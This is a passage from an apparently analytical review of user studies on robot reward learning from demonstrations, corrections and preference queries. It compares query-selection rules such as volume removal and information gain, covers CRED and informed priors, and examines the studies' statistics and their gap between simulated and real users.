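The F statistic compares the variation between learners with the variation left after allowing for differences between participants. Its second number, here 12, reflects the amount of data. For four learners in this kind of test, it should be three times one less than the number of participants, or 42 for 15 people and 12 for five. Mehta and Losey report 42 for their questionnaire but 12 for regret, without explaining the difference. They may have averaged across the groups or tested one task at a time. In both cases, the regret test appears to use only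 five values per learner. An F of 6.942 is still fairly strong evidence with that little data (p < 0.01), but comparisons within single tasks involve only five people each.

It is also not very surprising that adversarial IRL and the Atari method lost. Both train the robot by trial and error, and the researchers blame the Atari method's poor performance on the small amount of data. The comparison is relevant because six interactions are a realistic number to ask of a person standing next to a robot. But it mainly shows that the new learner can work with very little data, not that its mix of feedback is a good one.

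### What the participants thought

After working with each learner, participants filled in a questionnaire with four scales of two statements each. For example, one scale combined "It was easy to provide feedback to the robot" with its opposite. The table shows the overall test for each scale and the p-values comparing the new learner with each of the others.

| Scale | F(3,42) | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial IRL | Atari method |
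|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving feedback was easy | 1.707 | 0.486 | 0.7 | 0.185 |
| The robot learned the task | 11.982 | < 0.05 | < 0.05 | < 0.05 |
| Liked giving different kinds of feedback | 0.225 | 0.689 | 0.571 | 0.427 |
| Would use this method again | 4.263 | 0.353 | < 0.05 | < 0.05 |

Participants thought the robot learned best from the new learner, which agrees with the regret scores. When asked about using it again, they preferred it to the two slow methods, adversarial IRL and the Atari method, but not detectably to behaviour cloning, which was also fast. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that people may have preferred the two faster methods partly because they finished sooner. The difference in speed probably can't explain the ratings of how well the robot learned, because the new learner was also rated above behaviour cloning, and both took about 10 minutes.

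As in the DemPref study, people did not find the new system detectably easier. This may be because guiding an arm by hand is already fairly easy, which leaves little room for improvement. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes another study in which people guided an arm by hand, in this case to carry a mug of coffee. The workload was generally low, which the paper suggests was because participants had no time pressure and no explicit feedback on their performance. If all the methods in a study feel easy, a seven-point scale may not show differences between them.

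The results on the scale about different kinds of feedback are less favorable to the new learner. Mehta and Losey argue that people should be able to use whichever kind suits the moment. But participants reported liking variety about equally whether they had just used three kinds of feedback or only one, and the differences between learners were smaller than chance alone would usually produce. Perhaps participants did not value variety for its own sake. They may also have found the question hard to answer because the researchers had fixed the number of demonstrations, corrections and preferences in advance, which left them no choice during the session.

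### Why the study does not test mixing

In simulation, the new learner did better with all three kinds of feedback than with one or two. Mehta and Losey used that result to decide what to give participants, so they assumed the benefit of mixing in the user study, where nobody taught the new learner with demonstrations alone or any other subset of the three. The new learner beat behaviour cloning, but the two differed in both algorithm and feedback, and the results don't show how much each difference contributed.

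The simulation suggests that the algorithm matters a great deal. The new learner had lower regret than the Atari method even when both used only demonstrations and preferences, but behaviour cloning did better than the new learner when both had six demonstrations. A version of the new learner restricted to demonstrations might therefore have lost to behaviour cloning with people as well. That result would have made the case for mixing feedback types much stronger.

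The user study also left out DemPref, because the researchers wanted to test robots that start with no knowledge of the relevant features, and DemPref needs that knowledge. They compared the two systems only with simulated people, so no real participants tested the claim that DemPref performs better when it has all the features and worse when one is missing.

This study and the DemPref study used different controls, one a keyboard and the other hand guidance. The system that relied on demonstrations alone did badly with the keyboard, but with hand guidance, behaviour cloning from demonstrations alone was the closest rival on the question of future use. These results fit the idea that queries help most when demonstrating is difficult. However, the robots, tasks and algorithms also differed, so testing the idea requires a study in which the same people teach the same learner with both kinds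 of control.

### How people use corrections

Mehta and Losey report in a footnote that, with behaviour cloning and adversarial IRL, no participant chose to correct part of the robot's motion, even though they could do this instead of giving another full demonstration. After two demonstrations, the robot's behaviour was still so far from what they wanted that they preferred to show the whole task again.

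A correction makes sense only when most of the motion is already right. Simulated users give corrections whenever the experiment requires them, but people seem to judge first whether the robot is worth correcting. The value of corrections may therefore depend on how quickly the robot learns the basic task from its first demonstrations, since users could end up never correcting a slow learner.

People also have trouble limiting a correction to the part that needs it. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025) compares two ways of teaching a robot long tasks, one of which lets people correct part of a motion. Non-expert users found it hard to decide when to start and stop, and kept correcting until the end of the task. Five mentioned this in their comments. The robot learned skills directly rather than a reward function, but the same habit could mislead a reward learner. Mehta and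 Losey's learner treats everything in a correction as better than what the robot would have done. If a person fixes the angle of a cup and then keeps hold of the arm for the rest of the motion, the learner also treats the rest as a deliberate improvement.

Correcting a robot in words might avoid this problem, since a person can say what is wrong without touching the robot. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes an in-person study in which 12 people typed corrections. They saw the robot's current motion next to a target motion that was optimal under a reward function the researchers chose, so they knew what the robot should do. They watched in simulation because some rival methods made the arm move erratically, and the researchers considered this unsafe on the real robot.

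The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical Franka arm. Their learner recovered the intended reward by the end of the corrections and then maintained its performance, while the rival methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. This is good evidence that a learner can use corrections written by real people. It is weaker evidence about combining the two sources, because experts supplied the demonstrations, whereas the main difficulty in the DemPref study was that ordinary participants could not demonstrate well.

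### Dividing the teaching between people and methods

Other recent projects also divide the teaching among several people. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a Franka arm starts from existing demonstrations of varying quality, and annotators then compare recordings of its behaviour. For some tasks, the annotators choose their own criteria, such as speed, smooth motion, neat plating of food and whether the robot damages the toast. This could help with missing features, because people can name qualities that no engineer thought to list. But the annotators haven't struggled with the robot's controls or waited for it to generate a question, so the project can't show how one person would experience both demonstrating and comparing.

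Demonstrations by ordinary people remain a weak point however they control the robot. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people recorded 168 demonstrations by guiding an arm by hand, using a joystick and making gestures. Most had never controlled a robot by gesture, and five had never guided one by hand. About 4% of the demonstrations were unsafe to replay in full because they could have damaged the robot or the equipment. A simulated user that makes random errors when choosing a trajectory can also produce a poor demonstration, but simulations seldom account for the damage that replaying it could cause.

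*REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) describes a robot that decides for itself which kind of help to request while it carries out a task. It samples many possible continuations of its motion and compares them. If they fall into two clear groups, such as going left or right around an object, it asks the person to choose between them. If they are spread out with no clear pattern, it may ask the person to take over the controls.

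The robot compares these options by estimating how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of help and applying a larger penalty to help that demands more from the person. A choice between two options counts as 2 units of input, while taking over six dimensions of movement for 10 time steps counts as 60. The method uses these counts only to rank the penalties, so the designer still has to decide how much larger the penalty for 60 units should be than the penalty for 2. This is still more realistic than counting every interaction equally, as Mehta and Losey did.

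Hagenow and Shah tested their method with people and a real robot, and report that it let participants complete tasks with little input. However, the robot asked for immediate help and did not learn a reward function. Their method also assumes that a person who takes over the controls knows what to do and makes only random errors. The participants who taught the Fetch arm from a keyboard would have fit that assumption poorly.

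INQUIRE, a system by Fitzgerald and colleagues, applies a similar idea to reward learning. It asks for a demonstration, a correction or a preference, whichever should be most informative about the reward. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists it as a rare learner that handles several types of feedback, but notes that it was tested only with simulated teachers. A robot that makes this choice needs to know how reliable a particular person is at each kind of feedback. If it assumes that people demonstrate as well as an optimiser, it will ask for too many demonstrations, which will be hardest on the people least able to give them.

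## Whether people find the chosen queries easier and more informative

One participant in the DemPref study found the robot's questions "tricky". The robot had chosen them using a rule called volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues argue that another rule, information gain, produces questions that are easier to answer. They compared the two rules on simulated users and then on people. Unlike the comparisons of whole systems in the previous section, this one changed only the rule, so any difference in the results should come from the rule.

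### Volume removal and the pointless question

When the learner updates its belief on an answer, the total of its probabilities shrinks below 1 before the software rescales it. Volume removal picks the query Q expected to shrink it most, which means the one that maximises

E_q E_w [1 − P(q | Q, w)]

Here q is the person's answer, and E stands for an average, taken over the possible answers and over the weights in the current belief. For a choice between two trajectories, the expression depends on a single number p, the probability that the learner gives to the answer "A":

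expected volume removed = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This score reaches its maximum of one half when p is 0.5, so the rule selects questions whose answers the robot cannot predict. The robot may fail to predict an answer because it has not learned what the person wants, or because the options are so alike that the person would pick at random. Both kinds of question get the same score, although only the first kind is worth asking.

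Showing the same trajectory twice is the extreme case. Whatever the person wants, they are equally likely to choose either copy, so p is exactly 0.5 and the query gets the highest possible score. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved this for any number of options. They also give a less extreme example, in which a robot must learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally probable. Volume removal splits the range in half by offering the person a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

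### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Information gain is the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits. It can be rewritten as a difference:

I(w; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_w [H(q | w, Q)]

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. H(q | Q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The term after the minus sign is the person's own uncertainty, which is how close to a coin toss their answer would be if their weights were known, averaged over the weights that remain possible.

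When a query shows two identical trajectories, the robot and the person each have 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, so the information gain is zero. That is the lowest possible gain, yet the same query maximizes the volume removal objective. In an ideal query, half the candidate weights make the person almost certain to choose A, and the other half make B almost certain. The robot's uncertainty is again 1 bit, but the person's is close to zero. Volume removal gives this query the same score as the identical pair.

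The earlier worked example shows how the two rules can disagree. After the demonstration, the learner assigned a 62% probability to the person being "hasty". The table gives the scores of three possible next questions, calculated with a rationality coefficient of 1.

| Query | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct against wide (reward gap of 1) | 0.4936 | 0.991 | 0.840 | 0.151 |
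| Two similar motions (gap of 0.2) | 0.4997 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Direct against itself | 0.5000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

Volume removal ranks the three questions in reverse order of usefulness. The useful question comes last because the robot already considers "hasty" more likely and can predict the answer slightly better than chance.

A rule that selects questions by how much the robot will learn penalises those the person would struggle with, because a noisy answer teaches the robot little. The rule therefore needs no separate bonus for easy questions, and it takes about as much computation as volume removal. The 2019 paper also claimed a guarantee that picking queries one at a time comes close to the best possible series, but the journal version dropped that claim.

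Volume removal worked in earlier research despite this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the software searching for a query usually gets stuck before it finds the best-scoring one, which is pointless. The queries where it gets stuck are often more informative.

### Fewer wrong answers from simulated users

The simulations covered Driver, Tosser, Fetch Reach and the abstract control problem, with 100 random reward functions for each. With information gain, the learner reached a given alignment in fewer queries on all four. The simulated users also picked the wrong option, the one with the lower true reward, less often. The difference was largest in the early queries.

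Some runs also allowed the answer "about equal". The researchers modeled this answer with a parameter δ, the smallest difference a person can notice, and set it to 1. At that value, a simulated user who sees two identical trajectories answers "about equal" 46% of the time. Volume removal then no longer gives the identical pair the top score, and it improved a lot, but information gain still learned faster. When the researchers drew each user's δ at random and hid it from the learner, allowing "about equal" still worked better than forcing a choice.

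Choosing queries by information gain was almost certain to reduce wrong answers in these simulations, because it avoids questions that are hard under the Boltzmann formula, and the same formula determined the simulated users' mistakes.

How much easier information gain's questions appear also depends on the baseline. In the 2019 paper, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries, which are often easy because two random motions usually differ a good deal. Its achievement is to keep questions easy while making them informative. A large part of its advantage in ease over volume removal reflects how hard the volume removal questions are.

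The main simulations may also have put volume removal at a disadvantage. To save time, the researchers had each rule pick from a fixed list of 500,000 random queries. The original kind of search could get stuck, which had accidentally protected volume removal, but a search through a fixed list doesn't. When they repeated the comparison with the original search on every task except Fetch, information gain won again.

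### Thirty questions in mixed order

In the user study, 15 participants answered questions about Driver and Tosser on a screen, and 12 answered questions about the physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain. The order was random, and participants did not know which rule had been used to choose each question. They had to pick one trajectory because the researchers left out the "about equal" option.

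To make answers more consistent, the researchers described the features in plain language and had participants rank them before the questions. This treated both rules alike, but it probably made every question easier than it would be in a home or factory, because someone who has just decided that clearance matters most can check clearance first.

The researchers also simplified the Fetch task by dropping the arm's speed as a feature. They had the arm move straight to its final position instead of following 19 separate commands, as it did in simulation.

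After every question, participants rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart. At the end of Driver and Tosser, they watched the best trajectory under the reward learned with each rule and rated how far they agreed that the one from information gain fitted their preferences better. The researchers skipped this step on Fetch because computing the best trajectory would have taken too long.

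| Outcome | Driver | Tosser | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from information gain were easier | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 |
| Fewer questions with indistinguishable options | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | no significant difference reported |
| Final trajectory from information gain fitted better | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | not asked |

The result on ease is convincing because it appeared on three quite different tasks, one with a real robot, and participants could not have been favouring a method they recognised. The p-values are probably too small, because the test seems to treat repeated ratings from one person as independent, a problem a later section discusses. The answers about indistinguishable options also fit the theory, since volume removal showed people several pairs they could not tell apart.

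The final comparison is weaker. Each participant gave one rating per task, and the statement they rated seems to have always named the information gain trajectory as the better one. People tend to agree with statements they are given. Neither paper mentions reversing the wording for half the participants, which would have cancelled out this tendency.

### Faster learning remains a simulated result

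The study could not directly test whether information gain needs fewer queries with people, because the researchers had no true weights from which to calculate alignment. The closest substitute is people's preference between the final trajectories. After 15 answers with each rule, people preferred the behaviour that came from information gain, so the learner had apparently learned more with that rule on Driver and Tosser from the same number of queries. Because this comparison was made only after 15 answers, it doesn't show how many queries a person would save.

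The researchers could have measured how informative the queries were more directly with the same participants. They had each person's ranking of the features, and could have checked after every answer how well the learned weights agreed with it. They could also have asked a few extra questions that neither rule had picked, and tested which set of learned weights predicted the answers better. Neither paper reports such a check.

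Neither paper describes a demonstration in this study. The 2019 paper is about preference queries alone and mentions demonstrations only as a possible extension. The journal paper presents DemPref, but its account of the study goes straight from the ranking of features to the questions. The journal paper's default starting point is a uniform belief. The study therefore supports using information gain in a learner that only asks questions, and is only indirectly relevant to DemPref.

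The advantage of information gain might shrink after a demonstration. In simulation, it avoided wrong answers mainly in the early queries, when the robot had almost no information and could ask about large differences. A good demonstration settles many of those differences, leaving finer ones that are harder to judge whichever rule chooses the queries. A clumsy keyboard demonstration would settle fewer, so the early questions might stay easy. No study with people has compared information gain and volume removal after a demonstration, and the study comparing DemPref with IRL used only volume removal.

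### What a question reveals about the robot

In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) argue that a question can inform the robot but mislead the person about what the robot has learned. Suppose a robot putting away dishes has already learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. To get a clear answer about height, it shows one motion that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and never stacks them. The person concludes that the robot still hasn't learned where the dishes go.

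This example works only if the robot is not too certain that stacking matters far more than height. Otherwise, it could predict that the person would pick the motion that stacks the dishes, and it would not ask the question if it were choosing by information gain. The problem arises when a large contrast in the unknown feature is informative enough to outweigh some confusion from the known one.

To avoid such questions, Habibian and colleagues model what the person infers. They summarise the robot's knowledge as z, which contains the average value of each feature in the behaviour the robot would choose now, and the spread of each feature across the rewards it still considers possible. They then assume that people expect a question to resemble this knowledge:

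P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and spread of the features in the trajectories a question shows. In the dishes example, suppose the robot's summary is a stacking error of 0 with no spread and a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. A question that shows two correct stacks at heights of 0.2 and 0.8 matches this summary exactly. A question that shows a correct stack at height 0.1 and a stack with an error of 1 at height 0.9 is at a squared distance of 0.51 from it. Under the model, the robot is about 1.7 times as likely to ask the first question as the second.

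The combined rule picks the question with the highest sum of information gain and λ times the probability that the person would then assign to the robot's actual state of knowledge. The researchers set λ to 1 and assumed that people remember the last three questions. As the robot learns, the information term falls towards zero, so later questions serve mostly to show the person what the robot knows.

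With 100 simulated users on each of two tasks, the robot learned about as fast using the combined rule as using information gain alone. Queries chosen by information gain alone revealed no more to the simulated users about what the robot knew than random queries did. The simulated users inferred what the robot knew using the researchers' own formula, so this result applies to real people only if they reason in roughly the same way.

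An online survey of 50 people gave the formula some support. Participants watched sets of three questions and rated how well the robot understood each of three preferences. They rated the robot as less sure about the features it was in fact unsure about (p < 0.001). Every question came from a rule designed only to reveal what the robot knew, so the survey shows that people can interpret such questions, but not that they misread informative ones. A second survey of 50 people found no detectable difference between questions that varied several features at once and those that varied one at a time (p = 0.66).

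### Ten people who never stopped answering

Two studies with a Fetch arm, each with 10 people, tested the objection directly. In the first, participants taught three tasks (stacking dishes, marking a target and sorting objects), once with information gain and once with the combined rule. They answered eight questions each time and could say "I don't know". Afterwards the robot played back the motion it had learned.

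Participants found the combined rule's questions easier (p < 0.01), more revealing, and better focused on what the robot was unsure about. Their ratings of the learned motion did not differ significantly (p = 0.233). Habibian and colleagues conclude that their rule learned as efficiently as information gain, but a study of 10 people could easily miss a moderate difference, so the evidence for equally fast learning still comes mainly from the simulation.

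In the earlier result, information gain produced easier questions than volume removal, but in this study it produced harder questions than the combined rule. In the simulation, the combined rule's questions were only slightly easier. Participants' comments suggest that the simulation left out the effort of comparing motions with different faults. Some did not know what to focus on when one motion got the height wrong but stacked correctly and the other did the reverse. The Boltzmann formula treats a question as easy whenever the total rewards are far apart, but a person has to work out those totals by weighing height against stacking, and may find that hard even when the answer would be clear on reflection.

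In the second study, 10 new participants answered up to 12 questions per task. For the sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. With the combined rule, participants recognised that the robot had not learned which cup to pick up but had learned which shelf to use and how far back to place the cup. With information gain, they were unsure about all three.

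In the dish-stacking task, participants could stop answering questions and put the robot to work whenever they thought it was ready. The robot usually had a good enough reward function after two to four questions. With information gain, participants were never confident enough to stop and answered all 12 questions, while with the combined rule they stopped after about six.

No simulation of query efficiency had included those eight or more unnecessary questions. A simulated user answers as many questions as the experiment requires, and the experimenter then determines when the robot had learned enough. A person can't see the learned reward and has to guess this from the robot's behaviour. An efficient rule may therefore reduce the number of questions the robot needs without reducing the number a person answers, because the person doesn't know when the robot has learned enough.

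Ten people is a small sample. The researchers counted the robot as ready once its regret fell below 0.2, but regret depends on what each person wanted, and the paper doesn't explain how they determined that. One participant changed preferences several times, so the researchers could not tell when the robot was ready for that person. The study also lacks an obvious comparison, a robot that uses information gain but performs its current best motion every few questions so the person can judge it directly. That might fix the problem without changing the questions. The stopping rule described earlier is another option, since it would end the questions without waiting for the person to do so.

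Bıyık and colleagues agree in their journal paper that questions chosen for information gain can be easy to answer and still mislead. The two findings are compatible because participants in the 2019 study were never asked what they thought the robot had learned.

### Better candidates for the same rule

Information gain can only pick from the questions that the software generates. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, keep the rule and change the candidates. Their system learns from preference queries alone, starting from a uniform belief, and builds each question in three steps:

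1. The software draws many sets of weights from the current belief and keeps a few that differ strongly from each other.
2. For each of these, it plans the motion that would be best if those weights were the person's true ones.
3. It scores every pair of motions by information gain and keeps the best pair.

The system also repeats this in altered scenes, for example with the objects on a table moved or a road resurfaced, and searches for the scene that gives the most informative pair. A person who dislikes asphalt can show this only if one route crosses asphalt and another avoids it.

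The user study compared CRED with two other methods. The random-motion method uses information gain to choose among random motions in randomly altered scenes. The average-belief method shows motions that are best under the average of the current belief, with some random variation. Twenty-five people from a university campus used all three methods on two tasks, answering six questions per method on each task. In one task, a robot arm carried coffee across a cluttered table, and in the other, a delivery robot crossed a street network. Participants saw the motions as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene.

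Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. This let them calculate accuracy with real people, as the correlation between the rewards that the true and learned weights assign to a range of possible behaviours. The table gives the median results.

| Measure | CRED | Random motions | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
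| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED did significantly better than both other methods on every measure, except that its accuracy on the coffee task was not significantly higher than that of random motions. These results are stronger evidence about learning from a fixed number of answers than the earlier study's, because they don't rely on people's opinions of the result. The workload scores come from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels.

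However, the instructions did not fully determine the true reward. On the coffee task, the researchers gave the length of the motion half as much weight as passing over electronics, but the preference they describe giving participants was only about electronics. A participant who followed the instruction perfectly and ignored length would have lowered the measured accuracy.

In the table, people rated the average-belief questions slightly easier than the random-motion ones, but the robot learned less from them. Information gain picked the random-motion questions, but people still found them the hardest of the three. The rule can avoid questions where the rewards are too close, but if all the candidates are strange motions, it has to pick two of them.

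### Larger gains with people than in simulation

In simulations with 10 users who had different rewards, CRED reached final accuracies of 0.979 on the coffee task and 0.906 on the delivery task, and passed 0.95 on the coffee task within 10 questions. The median accuracies with human participants were 0.97 on coffee and 0.78 on delivery after only six questions, so they aren't evidence that CRED learned much worse from people. The comparison is rough because every participant was instructed to use the same reward, which may have been easier or harder to learn than the simulated ones.

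On the delivery task, random motions were competitive with CRED in simulation, the only case in which a method with randomly altered scenes was not clearly worse. With people, they were well behind, at 0.57 against CRED's 0.78. Tung and colleagues point out that random motions don't have to reach the goal, which gives them a wider variety of features. This variety helps a simulated user that reads the features directly, but people found the motions harder to interpret. A person has to work out what a robot is doing before judging it, and two routes that wander off without delivering anything are hard to compare.

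The DemPref study also found that two systems that performed equally well in simulation performed differently when people used them. In both studies, the simulated user was unrealistically good at the harder task, which was steering the arm in one and interpreting odd motions in the other, so simulation overstated the performance of the method that demanded more of the person. This may also explain why the combined rule's questions were only slightly easier than information gain's for simulated users but clearly easier for people.

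## Aiming queries at what the demonstrations missed

A reward learner that starts from demonstrations picks up their mistakes, and its early queries may do little more than correct them. Merker and colleagues propose a way to avoid this and tested it on simulated users, then on 12 people in a study from October 2026. Their user study varies how the learner uses the demonstrations it already has, which neither of the whole-system comparisons did.

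### Why a neglected feature looks unimportant

Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a desk while staying away from a laptop and a colleague sitting nearby. Watching both at once is hard, so they concentrate on the laptop, and the arm's distance from the colleague varies widely. Merker and colleagues call this distance underspecified, meaning it matters to the teacher but their demonstrations don't show how.

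The Boltzmann model can represent this if each feature gets its own rationality coefficient:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

Each coefficient now represents how much attention the person paid to one feature. The formula contains only the products of coefficients and weights, so a person who cares about a feature but ignores it (β = 0) produces the same kind of demonstrations as a person who doesn't care about it (w = 0).

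A standard learner uses one coefficient for all features, so it can't represent neglect. It infers that the person doesn't care about the colleague, and more demonstrations of the same kind strengthen that inference.

### Sorting the features

The new method classifies each feature as well taught, underspecified or irrelevant before it makes any queries. This procedure comes mostly from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a May 2026 paper by the same three researchers.

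1. A large language model reads a description of the task and a list of the features. The software asks it 10 times per feature whether a typical person would consider that feature necessary. If most of the answers are no, the feature counts as irrelevant.
2. For each remaining feature, the software measures how much its value varies between demonstrations. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady.
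3. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the software compares each result with two reference distributions. One comes from simulated demonstrators who attended to the feature and the other from simulated demonstrators who ignored it.
4. The software picks the set of underspecified features that best explains the variation.

The demonstrations don't show whether the person neglected a feature or doesn't care about it, so the language model has to guess which features matter. If it wrongly marks a feature as relevant, there is little lasting harm, because the robot asks the person about it and the answers correct the mistake. The mistake is harder to correct when the model wrongly dismisses a feature, because the robot then starts out fairly sure that the person doesn't care about it. The researchers make this second mistake more likely by instructing the model to dismiss a feature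 when its relevance is unclear.

### Resetting the prior

The learner then builds what Merker and colleagues call an informed prior. It first approximates its belief from the demonstrations with a Gaussian (a bell curve), then treats each group of features differently. The table shows the centre and standard deviation of each belief in an invented example.

| Feature | True weight | Belief from demonstrations | Informed prior |
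|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop (well taught) | 0.7 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to colleague (underspecified) | 0.6 | 0.05 ± 0.1 | no value favoured |
| Distance to an apple (irrelevant) | 0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

The learner keeps its belief about the laptop, discards its belief about the colleague, and moves its belief about the apple to zero. The apple's weight of 0.2 came from a coincidence, such as the apple lying near the laptop. The new belief about the apple is about as narrow as the beliefs about well-taught features, or slightly wider if the language model's answers were split.

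In this example, the original belief makes the colleague's true weight of 0.6 about 3.7 million times less probable than 0.05. An answer to a good query multiplied the odds by 2.7 in the worked example near the start. At that rate, the person would have to give about 15 answers in a row favoring 0.6 before it became as probable as 0.05, whereas with the informed prior even the first answer has a noticeable effect.

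The informed prior also changes which queries the learner selects, even though the selection rule stays the same. That rule, information gain, favours queries about whatever the learner is uncertain about, which is now mainly the colleague. Merker and colleagues also tried keeping the misleading prior and aiming queries directly at the underspecified features. Learning was slower in simulation, so asking about the right feature isn't enough if the learner starts with high confidence in a wrong estimate of it.

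### Telling the person where to look

In the second part of the method, before the queries, the person gets a short explanation of which feature the robot is uncertain about and is asked to focus on that feature when comparing the two motions.

The learner then assumes that the person does exactly this. It sets the coefficients of all other features to zero, so it treats each answer as being only about the named feature. If the person doesn't comply, the learner can misinterpret the answer. Suppose the robot has asked about the laptop, and one motion stays farther from it but tilts the cup. The person picks the other motion to avoid a spill, and the learner records a preference for being close to the laptop. Mehta and Losey's simulated learner made the same kind of error when it lacked a feature, whereas this learner has the feature but ignores it by design.

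### Gains in simulation

Merker and colleagues simulated carrying coffee past a laptop and a person, and carrying a utensil past a stove and a person. Each task had four relevant and four irrelevant features. A simulated person gave 10 demonstrations while completely ignoring one or two relevant features, then answered queries. The researchers tested every choice of one or two ignored features on both tasks, which made 20 cases, and ran each case five times.

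The measure was normalised reward. This is the average true reward of the 20 motions in a test set that rank highest under the learned weights, scaled by the range of true rewards in the set.

The informed prior beat the standard learner by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after 10. The abstract's figure of "up to 30.8%" is the largest gap in any of the 20 cases at any number of queries. It occurred after four queries on the utensil task, when the simulated person had ignored both the distance to the human and whether the utensil pointed at them. Because this is the largest of so many differences, each based on five runs, it is probably partly due to luck, so the averages are a better guide to what a user could expect.

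Shrinking only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement than the full method, so most of the benefit seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations appeared to show about the underspecified features. But the method discards good information when it wrongly labels a well-taught feature as underspecified. The robot then started out worse and needed several answers to recover.

Explanations were less successful. The simulated person followed them literally and ignored every other feature. When one feature was underspecified, combining the informed prior with explanations did best after a few queries and then got worse. The standard learner leveled off lower with explanations than without them.

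Merker and colleagues explain that these answers can show that the named feature matters, but not how much compared with the others. As answers accumulate, the learner gives the named feature more weight. The weight vector has a maximum length of 1, so the weights of the well-taught features have to shrink.

### Twelve people and four conditions

The user study used the coffee task. Each of the 12 participants answered queries from a learner with the standard prior and from one with the informed prior, each with and without explanations. The researchers balanced the order of these four conditions.

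Participants learned that the cup should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. In each condition they watched three good motions, then answered 10 queries for a task in which the laptop was underspecified and 10 for a task in which the person was, for a total of 80 queries per participant across all conditions. They watched the motions in a simulator because some would have been unsafe on a real arm. The learner updated its belief after every answer, so each participant's queries depended on their earlier answers.

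Because the researchers had assigned the objectives, they could calculate normalised reward for real people. The table gives the results after 10 queries.

| Effect on normalised reward | F(1,11) | p | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed prior | 126.68 | < 0.001 | 0.920 |
| Explanation | 71.92 | < 0.001 | 0.867 |
| Interaction of the two | 15.33 | 0.002 | 0.582 |

The informed prior and the explanation each improved learning when used alone, and they did about equally well (p = 0.976 for the difference between them). The positive interaction means that together they added more than the sum of their separate gains.

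Partial eta squared is the share of variation an effect accounts for, after excluding variation from the other effects and from stable differences between participants. By convention, 0.14 already counts as large, according to *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations*. But these effect sizes reflect how consistent the gains were more than how big they were.

The researchers also report d_z, the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the participants' individual gains. It was 5.84 for the full method compared with the version that had neither part, so practically every participant's answers must have produced a better reward with the full method. A small average gain would give the same d_z if everyone's gain were nearly identical. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends effect sizes that account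 for the correlation between participants' repeated scores when the question is about change within a person, as it is here. These effect sizes are less suitable for predicting how much another group of users would benefit.

The gains were so consistent partly because the study removed many of the usual differences between people. Everyone pursued the same objectives, and the learner started from the same belief for everyone. The effect went in the same direction as in simulation and was very reliable among these 12 people. Merker and colleagues show the average rewards in a chart but don't state a percentage gain to compare with the 11.3% from simulation. A later section discusses what a sample of 12 can establish.

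### A program gave the demonstrations

A simulated person who completely ignored one feature, rather than the participants, supplied the demonstrations for each task. The researchers reused the same demonstrations for every participant and condition. They also gave the learner each feature's category (well taught, underspecified or irrelevant), so the study did not test the procedure for sorting features into these categories.

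Because every condition used identical demonstrations, differences in how well people demonstrate can't explain the results. The study gives good evidence that a learner should discard what demonstrations seem to show about a feature when it knows the demonstrator ignored that feature.

It doesn't show that real demonstrations have this kind of flaw or that the robot could detect it. A real person concentrating on the laptop may still steer away from a colleague most of the time. Their demonstrations would then contain some information about the colleague, which the informed prior would discard, so the standard prior might do better.

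Reusing the same demonstrations also means that the p-values only support generalizing to other people who answer queries after these particular demonstrations. If the random draw produced an unusually misleading set, all 12 participants faced the same unusually bad standard prior. Repeating the study with several sets would show how much the results depend on the demonstrations drawn.

Every condition in this study and in the simulations started from demonstrations, so neither can show whether a demonstration saves queries. The study that compared DemPref with IRL has the same limitation. If a flat prior on all the features did as well as the informed one, the robot wouldn't need the demonstrations.

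### Why explanations helped people more

In the user study, explanations improved the standard learner (p = 0.001), which they did not do in the long run in simulation. Combining the informed prior with explanations was also the best condition after 10 queries, whereas in simulation its advantage had faded when one feature was underspecified. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated results are averages over all the features that could be underspecified and the user study covered only two.

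One likely reason is that the simulated person could weigh four features at once without effort, so telling them to ignore three removed information without making the query easier. Real participants found the queries easier to answer with an explanation (p = 0.002) and better understood what each query was for (p = 0.026). One said it was "definitely easier to teach the robot" when they knew what the robot was unclear about.

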